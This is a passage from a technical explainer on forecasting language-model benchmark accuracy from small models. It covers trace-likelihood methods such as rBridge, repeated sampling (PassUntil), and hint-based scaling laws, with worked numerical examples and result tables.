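| Next, | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
| sub | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| tract | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 59 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Mean | | | | 1.47 | 0.61 |

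If more training raised the small model's probability for "Next," from 0.05 to 0.20, the ordinary mean would fall by 0.35 nats, but the rBridge score would stay the same. Doubling the probability of "59" would lower both by 0.17.

Koh and colleagues chose these weights because they expected the strong model's confidence to separate reasoning from presentation. A solution can open in many ways, so no single opening is very probable, but "84 − 59 =" has only one correct continuation. The separation is imperfect. Choosing between two valid methods is an important step, but even a strong model may not strongly favor either one, and rBridge would then give the choice a low weight. A stock phrase may get a high weight because it is predictable. The rescaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If the strong model's confidence ranges only from 0.97 to 1 within a trace, the token at 0.97 still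 gets a weight of zero.

LLM360's *rBridge*, a public code repository for the method, gives the formula as a weighted sum instead of a mean, which would make longer traces count for more. The code also implements a simpler scheme that scores only the tokens inside passages marked as key steps, and the repository lists the paper's probability weighting as "coming soon". Comparing published rBridge scores therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

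### Choosing the text to score

The reference text has to be familiar to the small model and also test whether it can do the task. The small model's own most probable output would be the most familiar, but scoring it would not test that ability. A strong model's reasoning is a compromise, since it is continuous prose and usually leads to the right answer.

Across five reasoning benchmarks, a 1B model's average NLL was 74.7% lower on GPT-4o's traces than on the benchmarks' own reference answers. Koh and colleagues take this as evidence that the traces are closer to the pretraining text. But part of the drop is probably due simply to the traces being longer, since many tokens in a long passage are easy to predict from the ones before, while a short answer consists almost entirely of tokens that are hard to predict. On MATH500, which already supplies full written solutions, the NLL fell by only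 about 20%, from 1.23 to 0.98 nats per token.

MATH500 also allowed a test of formatting, because an earlier method, ScalingBench, has public reference texts for that benchmark. Those texts consist of a strong model's reasoning followed by a formatted answer, with phrases such as "Final Answer:" and "I hope it is correct." Koh and colleagues compared how well a 1B model's NLL on the full text and on the reasoning alone predicted larger models' accuracy.

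| Text scored on MATH500 | Average NLL of the 1B model | Error for a 13B model (points) | Error for a 32B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own solutions | 1.23 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning plus formatted answer | 1.35 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Reasoning alone | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Cutting the ending made the forecasts more accurate, and the text with the lowest NLL gave the best forecasts. But the cut removed the answer as well as the stock phrases, so the comparison cannot show that formatting alone made the earlier forecasts less accurate. The differences are also small. The improvement for the 13B model is 0.11 percentage points, or about half a problem out of 500.

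### How much the weights add

Koh and colleagues also measured how the forecasts changed when they replaced the reference text and then added the weights. The errors below are for predicting a 13B model's accuracy from a 1B model trained on the same number of tokens, using checkpoints held out from the curve fit. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and the study used only its science and engineering subjects.

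| Benchmark | NLL on the benchmark's own reference (error in points) | NLL on the trace, equal weights (error in points) | rBridge (error in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.21 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| MATH500 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.06 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.48 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| HumanEval | 2.11 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| Average | 5.17 | 1.46 | 1.38 |

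Nearly all of the improvement comes from the trace. The weights lower the average error by another 0.07 points, and ARC-Challenge accounts for about 70% of that. The weights may add little partly because a strong model assigns a probability near 1 to most of the tokens it writes, so most weights are near 1 and the weighted score is close to the ordinary mean.

The weights helped more when the 13B model was fine-tuned before the accuracy test. On the four benchmarks with fine-tuning data, the average error fell from 1.55 to 1.30 points, mostly because of CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. For a 32B target without fine-tuning, it fell from 1.54 to 1.48.

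The trace helped least on MATH500 and HumanEval, whose reference answers are already full solutions. For a 32B target model, the NLL of HumanEval's reference programs gave slightly better forecasts than rBridge, with an error of 1.42 points against 1.47. A developer who already has good worked solutions may therefore gain little from generating new ones with a strong model. The benefit is greatest when the benchmark supplies only a short answer or the correct option.

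### Reusing the curve on a different training dataset

Predicting a large model's accuracy from a proxy score requires a curve relating the two, and fitting that curve requires a large model whose accuracy is already known. The method saves the most money if the developer can fit the curve once and reuse it for other datasets, since each new dataset would then need only a small model.

Koh and colleagues tested this with a curve that relates a 1B model's rBridge score to a 7B model's accuracy, fitted to models trained on OLMo-Mix-1124, an open collection of text. They then trained new 1B and 7B models on a trillion tokens from a different mixture of 85% English web text, 10% text in other languages, and 5% mathematics and code. They put the new 1B model's score into the old curve and compared the predicted accuracy with the new 7B model's actual accuracy.

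| Benchmark | 7B accuracy, original data | 7B accuracy, new data | Forecast for new data | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 0.04 |
| MATH500 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9% | 51.5% | 52.3% | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10.2% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 1.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 9.7 |

rBridge's average error is 2.5 points, half the 5.0-point average error of a forecast that the new dataset would give the same accuracy as the old one. That forecast needs no proxy model, but it was more accurate than rBridge on MMLU-Pro.

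On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 16 points, but rBridge predicted a fall of only 6. Koh and colleagues treat this result as an outlier, but changing the data affected accuracy most on this benchmark, which makes it the hardest test of whether the curve transfers. The trace score measures how well a model follows GPT-4o's reasoning, so it may miss a change in how well the model uses its own reasoning to choose between options. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already found that changing the pretraining data shifts the relationship between loss on ordinary text and loss on correct answers. The relationship between trace likelihood and accuracy may shift too.

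The forecasts were also correct about which dataset was better on all five benchmarks, but two of those results are weak evidence, because the two 7B models differed by four problems on MATH500 and both scored about as well as guessing on MMLU-Pro. Koh and colleagues left HumanEval out of the test because they could not extract any working program from the new 7B model's output.

Without the weights, the average error was 3.4 points instead of 2.5. Most of that difference again comes from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, where the unweighted trace had an error of 12.9 points. The unweighted trace was slightly more accurate on MATH500 and MMLU-Pro. All this evidence comes from a single new dataset, because training the two extra models took thousands of hours on H100 processors.

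### Eighty statistics from one reading

NLL is only one way to compare a model's predictions with a solution. Patel and colleagues calculate ten measures at every token. Suppose the next token in the trace is "59", and the small model gives "12" a probability of 0.45, "59" a probability of 0.30, and every other token less than 0.30.

| Measure | What it records | Value at "59" |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | Minus the log probability of the expert's token | 1.20 |
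| Top-1 accuracy | Whether the expert's token is the model's first choice | 0 |
| Top-2, top-3 and top-5 accuracy | Whether it is among the 2, 3 or 5 most probable tokens | 1 for each |
| Rank | Its position in the model's order of preference | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank | 0.5 |
| Margin | The highest probability minus that of the expert's token | 0.15 |
| Wrong-confidence | The highest probability if the first choice differs from the expert's token, otherwise 0 | 0.45 |
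| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability, from 0 to 1 | Depends on the other tokens |

They then average each measure over the trace in eight ways. One average treats all tokens equally. Two use the model's probability for the expert's token, or one minus that probability, as the weight. Two more use the entropy or one minus the entropy, and another two use the token's frequency in the expert solutions or one minus the frequency. The remaining weight follows a bell curve, and favours tokens whose NLL is close to the average for the trace. Ten measures and eight weightings make 80 statistics:

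statistic = Σ (w_t · m_t) / Σ w_t

where m_t is the measure at token t and w_t is its weight. Patel and colleagues reverse the sign of measures such as NLL so that a higher value should mean a better model. One pass through the solution supplies all the statistics, and the small model does not have to write anything. They use only the last 1,000 tokens of each trace because this worked better than using all of it.

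The weights all come from the small model's predictions or from counting tokens, so the expert has to supply only text, not probabilities. A person could write that text, or a commercial model whose developer does not release token probabilities could generate it. When Patel and colleagues reproduced rBridge for comparison, they replaced GPT-4o with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to get more reliable access to token probabilities.

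If the weights depend on the small model, the weighted average NLL can get worse when the model improves. Suppose that a trace has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the evaluator also uses those probabilities as weights, the average is 0.33 nats. If the model then gives the second token 0.3, the average rises to 0.38, because the harder token now counts for more. This can't happen with rBridge as long as the models share a tokenizer, because its weights are then the same for all of them.

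Some of the 80 statistics are therefore poor guides to a model's ability, and the user has to select or combine them using models whose accuracy is known. Patel and colleagues try a single statistic, a weighted sum of three, and a ranking formula that uses all 80. They find the best three by searching all 82,160 possible sets. They fit the ranking formula to pairs of models so that the more accurate model in a pair tends to get the higher score. Combinations ranked models from different developers much better than any single statistic did.

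No statistic was best for every purpose, but top-1 accuracy with more weight on rare tokens was the best single one for ranking models. Patel and colleagues suggest that nearly all models can predict commas and common words, while technical terms and key numbers separate good models from bad ones. This explanation is in tension with rBridge, which gives full weight to the tokens to which the strong model assigns the highest probability, including punctuation.

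### Forecasting accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute

Patel and colleagues also used their statistics to forecast how a model's accuracy would change later in its own training run. They fitted curves to public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B from the first 80,000 training steps and tested the curves' predictions at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute.

For each benchmark, they chose one of the 80 statistics without using the final result. They fitted each statistic on the first half of the early checkpoints, kept the one that best predicted the second half, and refitted it on all the early checkpoints. They compared the chosen statistic with a curve based on loss on ordinary web text and another based on the number of training steps. The table gives the error in predicted accuracy at the final checkpoint.

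| Benchmark | Chosen trace statistic (error in points) | Loss on web text (error in points) | Training steps (error in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
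| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The trace statistics had less than half the average error of either loss or training steps. They were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their main advantage was avoiding large misses. Their worst error was 6.9 points, compared with 13.1 for loss and 12.9 for training steps. A curve could fit the early checkpoints well and still miss by a wide margin. On HellaSwag, all three curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the early data, but two of them missed by about 10 points.

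For nine of the ten benchmarks, the procedure selected some form of top-k accuracy. This metric ignores how improbable a token is once it falls outside the top k, so a few very surprising tokens cannot dominate the average as they can with NLL. This may partly explain why it extrapolates well.

The curves behind the 18-fold horizon relate accuracy to the value of the statistic, so a developer at step 80,000 would also have to predict that value at step 1.4 million. Patel and colleagues tested such predictions separately, over a shorter, roughly fourfold horizon. They fitted a power law to the statistics up to step 350,000 and predicted them at step 1.3 million on six hard reasoning benchmarks. The average error was 3% of the range that each statistic covered during training. In a real forecast, errors in predicting the statistic would add to errors in converting it into accuracy.

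The accuracy forecasts also cover only multiple-choice benchmarks that Patel and colleagues describe as non-reasoning tasks. On the hard reasoning benchmarks, they forecast the statistics but not the accuracy. Every checkpoint comes from one 7B training run, so the experiment does not show that a small model's statistics can predict a larger model's accuracy.

### Wrong solutions and unfamiliar styles

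Strong models make mistakes, so some traces lead to wrong answers. Neither group removed these traces. Koh and colleagues report that filtering them out made very little difference in preliminary experiments. This is plausible for benchmarks that GPT-4o mostly gets right, and even a wrong solution may contain many correct steps. On a benchmark where the expert usually fails, the score would mainly measure how well the small model predicts bad reasoning. Patel and colleagues say it is still unclear how quickly the signal degrades as the expert gets worse.

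Style may be a bigger problem when the aim is to compare training datasets. If one dataset contains many solutions written by GPT-4o, a small model trained on it will assign a higher probability to GPT-4o's phrasing and get a better trace score, even if it is no better at mathematics. Koh and colleagues found no meaningful difference when they used traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, which suggests that the author matters little when the training data stays the same. A developer comparing datasets with different amounts of AI-written text could check for the problem by using traces from several authors, including people.

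Newer reasoning models write much longer solutions, in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Koh and colleagues did not test rBridge on solutions like these. Patel and colleagues used reasoning models as experts for their hard benchmarks, but they kept only the last 1,000 tokens, so they may have scored mostly the final write-up and left out the search for a method.

### When no stronger model exists

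This method only works on problems that a person or a stronger model can already solve. Solutions to grade-school mathematics problems are easy to get, and Koh and colleagues spent less than $10 per benchmark on traces from GPT-4o. But the forecasts that matter most for safety concern abilities that no current model has.

Patel and colleagues suggest that human specialists working with AI could write solutions in fields such as drug discovery and theorem proving. Their statistics would work with such text, but rBridge's weights would not, because a person does not assign a probability to every word. The unweighted trace is a reasonable substitute, since it did nearly as well as rBridge in most of Koh and colleagues' tests. But experts often skip steps that seem obvious, and a small model's NLL would partly measure how well it predicts text across those gaps.

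### Recognising a solution and producing one

A model can have a high trace score without being able to solve the problem. The 1B model's average NLL on the MATH500 reasoning was 0.98 nats per token. At that rate, its chance of writing a particular 200-token trace word for word is about 1 in 10^85. Its chance of solving the problem also includes the many other ways it could write a correct solution, and the trace score does not measure their probability.

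Trace scores also leave out wrong solutions, which may become more probable as quickly as right ones, just as wrong options do on multiple-choice tests. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compared ways of picking the correct answer from a set of candidates. Picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was the least accurate method on average on reasoning tasks, but it beat the paper's main method by 5 to 14 points on three sets of factual statements. The experiment compared answers under one model, while rBridge compares models on one solution, so it does not contradict rBridge's results. But it shows that a model's probabilities can be a poor guide to whether its reasoning is right.

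Reading a solution is also easier than writing one because every earlier step is already there and usually correct. A model trained only on expert solutions may never learn to recover from its own mistakes, a problem that *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) discusses as exposure bias. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) similarly distinguishes correct solutions from reachable ones. A solution is reachable if the small model could plausibly have written each step itself. A solution that depends on a clever first step may be easy for the model to follow but too hard for it to write.

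A model's ability to correct its mistakes can greatly affect its accuracy without affecting its trace score. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and two models each have a 95% chance of getting the next step right when all the earlier steps are correct. A model that never corrects its mistakes will solve 60% of the problems, while one that corrects half of them will solve about 78%. The two models could still have the same score on a trace that contains no mistakes.

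Within one pretraining run, a model's ability to follow solutions and its ability to write them probably improve together, which would explain why rBridge fits such runs well. They may stop improving together when the training method changes, for example if a developer adds training that teaches models to check their work. Directly measuring the ability to write solutions requires letting the small model generate its own text, either over many attempts or with a stronger model supplying some of the tokens.

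## Measuring near-zero accuracy with repeated sampling and partial hints

One model may solve a typical benchmark problem once in 100,000 attempts, and a model ten times its size may solve it once in 300, but both will probably score zero on an ordinary test. Researchers have found two ways to tell such models apart while keeping accuracy as the metric. They can let each model keep trying until it succeeds, or they can reveal part of a solution and then estimate what the model would score without help.

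### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version of the first approach PassUntil. The evaluator has the model answer the same question repeatedly, checks each answer straight away, and stops after r correct ones. If that took K attempts, the estimated success rate is

PU = r/K

One success in 400 attempts gives a success rate of 0.25%. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save time, and they give up on a question after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 on HumanEval. They don't calculate the success rate from the probability of a reference solution, because a question can have many correct solutions and a model can produce the same text from different token sequences.

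Stopping at the first success makes the estimated success rate too high on average, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. If K is the number of attempts, the estimate 1/K averages 4.7% when the true rate is 1%, and 69% when it is 50%. The bias is proportionally larger for weaker models, so it would make progress between models look slower than it is. Stopping at the second success and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead of r/K, where r is the number of successes, removes the bias. The bias may not have affected the HumanEval results. The rates that Hu and colleagues report for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they used a fixed number of attempts.

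PassUntil is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions because a weak model can guess the right answer far more often than it can work it out. Lucky guesses can also distort results on open questions. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task in which the model names a film from a row of emojis, Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 questions because the titles were common words such as "It". Small and large models passed these questions about equally often.

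### What rare successes cost

A model with success rate P needs 1/P attempts on average for one success, so a rate of 10^-5 takes about 100,000. The model still has a 37% chance of failing all 100,000 attempts. An estimate based on a single success has a standard error about as large as the rate itself. Cutting that error to about 30% of the rate takes about ten successes, or a million attempts.

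If an answer is 200 tokens long, 100,000 attempts at one problem take 20 million tokens. The smallest model in the 2023 study had 36 million parameters and trained on 720 million tokens. Sampling 100,000 answers from it for each of 100 problems would use about as much compute as its pretraining run, but only about 0.02% of the compute used to train the study's target model. Repeated sampling can therefore be worthwhile when the proxy is very small and the answers are short.

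### Why the success rate should follow a straight line

To turn success rates into a forecast, Hu and colleagues start from a power law for loss, as the mirage argument does, but give each token its own constant. For a model with N parameters, the loss on token i of a correct answer is

loss_i = c_i · N^(−α)

This makes three simplifications. Loss falls to zero with enough scale, it falls at the same rate α for every token, and one correct answer is so much more probable than the others that the rest can be ignored. Adding up the token losses and reversing the logarithm gives the probability of the whole answer:

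success rate = exp(−Σ loss_i) = exp(−c · N^(−α))

where c is the sum of the c_i. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α · log N

The left-hand side plotted against log N is a straight line with slope −α. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in parameters halves −log(success rate).

| Parameters | Success rate | −log(success rate) | log(−log(success rate)) |
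|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.001% | 11.51 | 2.44 |
| 100 million | 0.3% | 5.76 | 1.75 |
| 1 billion | 5.6% | 2.88 | 1.06 |
| 10 billion | 24% | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| 100 billion | 49% | 0.72 | −0.33 |

With one attempt at each of 100 questions, the two smallest models would usually both score zero, and the ability would seem to emerge at a billion parameters. The last column falls by 0.69 at every step, so a researcher could predict the later success rates from accurate measurements of the first two.

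OpenAI used nearly the same formula to forecast GPT-4's coding score, but with compute in place of parameters. It averaged the logarithms of individual problems' pass rates, whereas the simplest version of PassUntil takes the logarithm of the average pass rate. If any problem has a measured pass rate of zero, OpenAI's average becomes infinite, which helps explain why it left out problems that some of its models had never solved.

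### The forecast that missed by 0.05%

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They used the six smaller models in each series to predict the success rate of the largest.

They made two kinds of forecast. The simpler one fits one line to the average success rate. The other fits a line to each problem and averages the predictions, because success rates rise much faster on some problems than on others. From the smallest model to the 1.5B model, the success rate on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5B model reached only 0.8%.

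| Test | Training data | Actual rate | Forecast from a single line | Forecast from separate lines | Relative error with separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

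The 0.05% error is relative to the success rate, so the forecast missed by 0.003 percentage points. This forecast is the best of four results, and some of its accuracy must be luck. Even with 1,600 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the measured rate could have a standard error of up to 0.05 percentage points, much larger than the miss.

The forecast also covered a short range: the 2.4B model took only about 2.5 times as much compute to train as the largest model in the fit, while OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned a factor of a thousand. For problems with too few successes to fit a line, Hu and colleagues supplemented sampling by predicting the loss on the reference answer and converting it into a success rate, using the relationship they had found on easier problems. They regard this step as a way to save compute, and say more sampling would make it unnecessary.

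### Accelerated emergence

PassUntil also revealed tasks that improve faster than the straight line predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must learn an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the line bent downwards as the models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the line's shape.

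The bend can make a forecast far too low. Suppose that in the invented example −log(success rate) halved between 10 and 100 million parameters, but then fell to a quarter of its value between 100 million and 1 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model would succeed 24% of the time, instead of the 5.6% extrapolated from the two smaller models.

Hu and colleagues prove that needing to get several steps right, a common explanation for emergence, cannot cause the downward bend if each step follows the straight-line law and the overall success rate is the product of the steps' rates. The model soon gets the fast-improving steps right almost every time, and the slowest-improving step then limits further progress, so the line stays straight or flattens. Multiple steps can still make accuracy rise steeply on an ordinary graph, as in the p^L formula.

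Hu and colleagues' alternative explanation is that a model contains several mechanisms, or circuits, that can solve the task. A crude one may work best in small models, while a more general one starts out worse but improves faster. If each follows its own straight line and the model's success depends on the better one, the overall line bends downwards where the general mechanism takes over. A curve based on two circuits fitted the data better than a straight line, but it has twice as many adjustable parameters and was fitted to at most seven points. The researchers call their test of this explanation superficial.

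Averaging over questions could produce the same bend without a change in mechanism. Suppose one question starts easier but improves slowly, while another starts harder but improves quickly. Their average success rate follows the first question at small scale and the second at larger scale, so it bends downwards even if each question follows a straight line. Hu and colleagues fitted only averages on these tasks, which had 20 questions each, because they expected the questions to be about equally hard. Fitting each question separately would help rule this out.

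### Later tests of the law

The straight line has held up in larger models whose accuracy is already above chance. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula to twelve benchmarks, using models with up to 17 billion parameters and replacing parameter count with compute in the formula. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, though the error on GSM8K was 5.6 points. But they fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their results therefore support the shape of the curve but don't show that the formula can make predictions from near-zero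 scores.

In a 2025 study of generative benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far ahead such a law can predict. They sampled up to 10,000 answers from Pythia models for each of 128 GSM8K problems, then used the smaller models to predict the largest model's pass@k. Forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts were reliable only if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and for 10,000 attempts that minimum rose to about a thirtieth.

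They also added a floor to the formula, a part of −log(pass@k) that more compute can't remove. The floor was close to zero at about 100 attempts or more, but around 2 at the smallest values of k. A floor of 2 would cap accuracy at about 14%, however large the model. Stronger models do far better than that on GSM8K, so the floor probably reflects the Pythia models' training or the difficulty of fitting the curve rather than a real limit.

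### Helping the model and correcting for the help

If a model succeeds too rarely for repeated sampling to be practical, the evaluator can give it some help and then estimate how often it would succeed alone. Correcting for the help is the difficult part. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested two corrections that Google DeepMind researchers had proposed for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

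The milestone method splits a task into stages, starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already complete, and multiplies the success rates. Three stages with 10% success rates give an estimate of 0.1%, and measuring each 10% rate takes far fewer attempts than measuring 0.1% directly. But an agent can also succeed without passing the chosen milestones in order. When Højmark and colleagues counted every correct final answer as a success, the true rate lay outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the true rate.

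In the other method, an expert looks through the agent's suggested next steps, starting with the most probable, and picks the first useful one. If that step is number i on the list, the method multiplies its success estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the expert accepts the first suggestion. An agent whose first suggestion is right ten times in a row therefore gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024, though it might have succeeded almost every time without help. The estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the true success rates.

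### Three kinds of partial hint

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, avoid a fixed correction. They test several models with different amounts of help and use the results to work out how much the help is worth. The amount is the hint level H, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. The quantity of fine-tuning data plays a similar role in the emergence law.

Two of their methods put part of a correct solution into the prompt. Truncation reveals the first part of the solution, and masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. Take this solution to the pencil problem: "There are 7 × 12 = 84 pencils. Now subtract the 59 that she handed out." At H = 0.5, the model might see:

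| Method | Hint |
|---|---|
| Truncation | There are 7 × 12 = 84 pencils. |
| Masking | There □ 7 × □ = □ pencils. □ subtract □ 59 □ she □ □ |

Neither hint states the final answer, because the model could then simply copy it.

The third method, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. At each step, the evaluator adds the two models' logits and samples the next token from the result:

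mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

Suppose the small model gives "multiply" a logit of 1 and "add" a logit of 2, while the teacher gives them 3 and 0. If these are the only options and the evaluator samples at a temperature of 1, the small model alone chooses "multiply" 27% of the time. This rises to 62% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1. As H grows further, the teacher's logits determine the choice almost entirely. Both models then continue from the chosen token.

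### From hinted scores to a forecast

Van Adrichem and colleagues fit one formula to the accuracy of all the small models at all the hint levels:

L(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

- L(C, H) is the predicted accuracy. It has nothing to do with pretraining loss.
- C is the logarithm, to base 10, of the model's compute or parameter count.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
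- A and the L inside the brackets are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve.
- F is the floor, where accuracy stays until the curve rises above it.
- β₁ and β₂ measure the effects of scale and hints, and β₃ sets where the curve starts to rise.

The ratio β₂/β₁ is the increase in C that helps as much as raising H from 0 to 1. If β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 6, that increase is 4, which corresponds to 10,000 times as much compute. The forecast for a large model is the value of the formula at that model's C with H = 0.

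For a worked example with invented numbers, take these two values, a floor of 2%, limits of 0 and 1, and β₃ = −35.5.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint (H = 0) | Half hint (H = 0.5) | Full hint (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 10^19 | 2% | 2% | 27% |
| 10^20 | 2% | 8% | 62% |
| 10^23 | 27% (forecast) | | |

The three small models are indistinguishable without hints. The full-hint column shows how quickly accuracy rises with compute, and the bottom row of small models shows how quickly it rises with hints. Combining the two rates gives a predicted accuracy of 27% for the 10^23 model. This prediction depends on the trade-off between compute and hints being the same for large models as for small ones, and staying the same as the hint shrinks to nothing.

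### Results on GSM8K and harder tests

The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. Without hints, models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOPs scored near zero on GSM8K. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to predict the accuracy of the 10^23-FLOP model from models with at most 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of the compute. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true value, 25.9%. A standard fit, which draws an S-shaped curve through the same models' unhinted scores, gave a prediction 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10^22 FLOPs.

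With only the three smallest models, however, the standard fit was too high. It can miss in either direction because tiny differences between near-zero scores determine the curve's slope. Suppose one model scores 0.5% and another with ten times the compute scores 1%. An S-shaped curve through these points predicts about 8% after another thousandfold increase in compute. If the second model had scored 2%, the prediction would be 58%.

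The largest error was for Qwen2.5, a family of models that had already been trained further after pretraining, on the competition mathematics exam AIME. The standard curve was fitted to the two smallest models and predicted almost 100% for the 32B model, which scored 12%, an error of 88.2 percentage points. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was off by 3.0 points.

Hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 percentage points across Delphi and four families of further-trained models on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Averaging truncation and masking beat the standard fit in 17 of the 19 main comparisons. Those comparisons excluded families in which every model scored above zero without hints, so the results apply mainly to cases where the standard fit has little usable data.

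### Which hints carry information

A hint that makes a benchmark easier is useful for forecasting only if it helps models that are close to solving a problem more than models that are far from it. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that supplies the correct answer with probability H and otherwise has no effect. At H = 0.5, every model with zero unhinted accuracy would score 50%, whatever its underlying ability. They prove that a hint can't improve a forecast if its effect depends only on the unhinted score.

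Repeated attempts pass this test, because some models that fail on the first attempt succeed in far fewer tries than others. Van Adrichem and colleagues treated pass@k as another kind of hint, with H increasing by 1 each time the number of attempts doubles. This generally did better than the standard fit but worse than the average of truncation and masking.

Partial solutions help only if the model can use them. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% with truncation, even when given the whole solution except the final answer. Logit mixing can raise the accuracy of much weaker models because the teacher directly influences every token they write. The formula also fit logit mixing better, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points across all the Delphi models, compared with roughly 3 for truncation and masking across the families tested.

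### Random seeds, opposite errors and unsuitable teachers

Logit mixing was much more accurate when it used several copies of each small model, trained with different random seeds, which set details such as the starting parameters. With three seeds at each smaller budget, the mean error over nine different sets of fitted models was 3.3 percentage points. With only the original Delphi models, most of which had a single seed, the error was 10.2 points. The extra runs take little compute, since three runs at 10^20 FLOPs use 0.3% of the compute of one run at 10^23.

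Beyond a tenfold increase in compute on Delphi, masking forecasts were substantially too low and truncation forecasts were substantially too high. Their average did well because the errors partly cancelled out, but they may not cancel out on another benchmark. A large gap between the two forecasts is a reason to distrust the average.

Logit mixing also needs a teacher that uses the same tokenizer as the small models. For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues could use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher, with the correct solution in its prompt. Most other families have their own tokenizers, so the teacher had to come from the same family. These teachers often wrote unnatural solutions that mentioned the hint, and forecasts made with them were poor.

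On Qwen2.5, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models had weaker preferences between tokens, so the same H gave the teacher more influence over them. At H = 1, when the teacher's first choice differed from the model's, the teacher's choice ranked first 51% of the time with the 0.5B model but only 37% with the 7B model. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match each model's mostly corrected the order. It also reduced the forecast error for the 32B model from 6.4 points to 4.8, which is still large given that the model scores about 12%.

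### Hints for coding agents

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated sampling with hints to predict which base models will become good coding agents after further training. Base models almost never complete agentic coding tasks alone, often because they can't use the tools correctly. Yu and colleagues therefore took successful attempts by stronger agents and ran the task's tests after every code change to find the first one that made the tests pass. They gave the base model everything before that change and let it try to finish the task 16 times.

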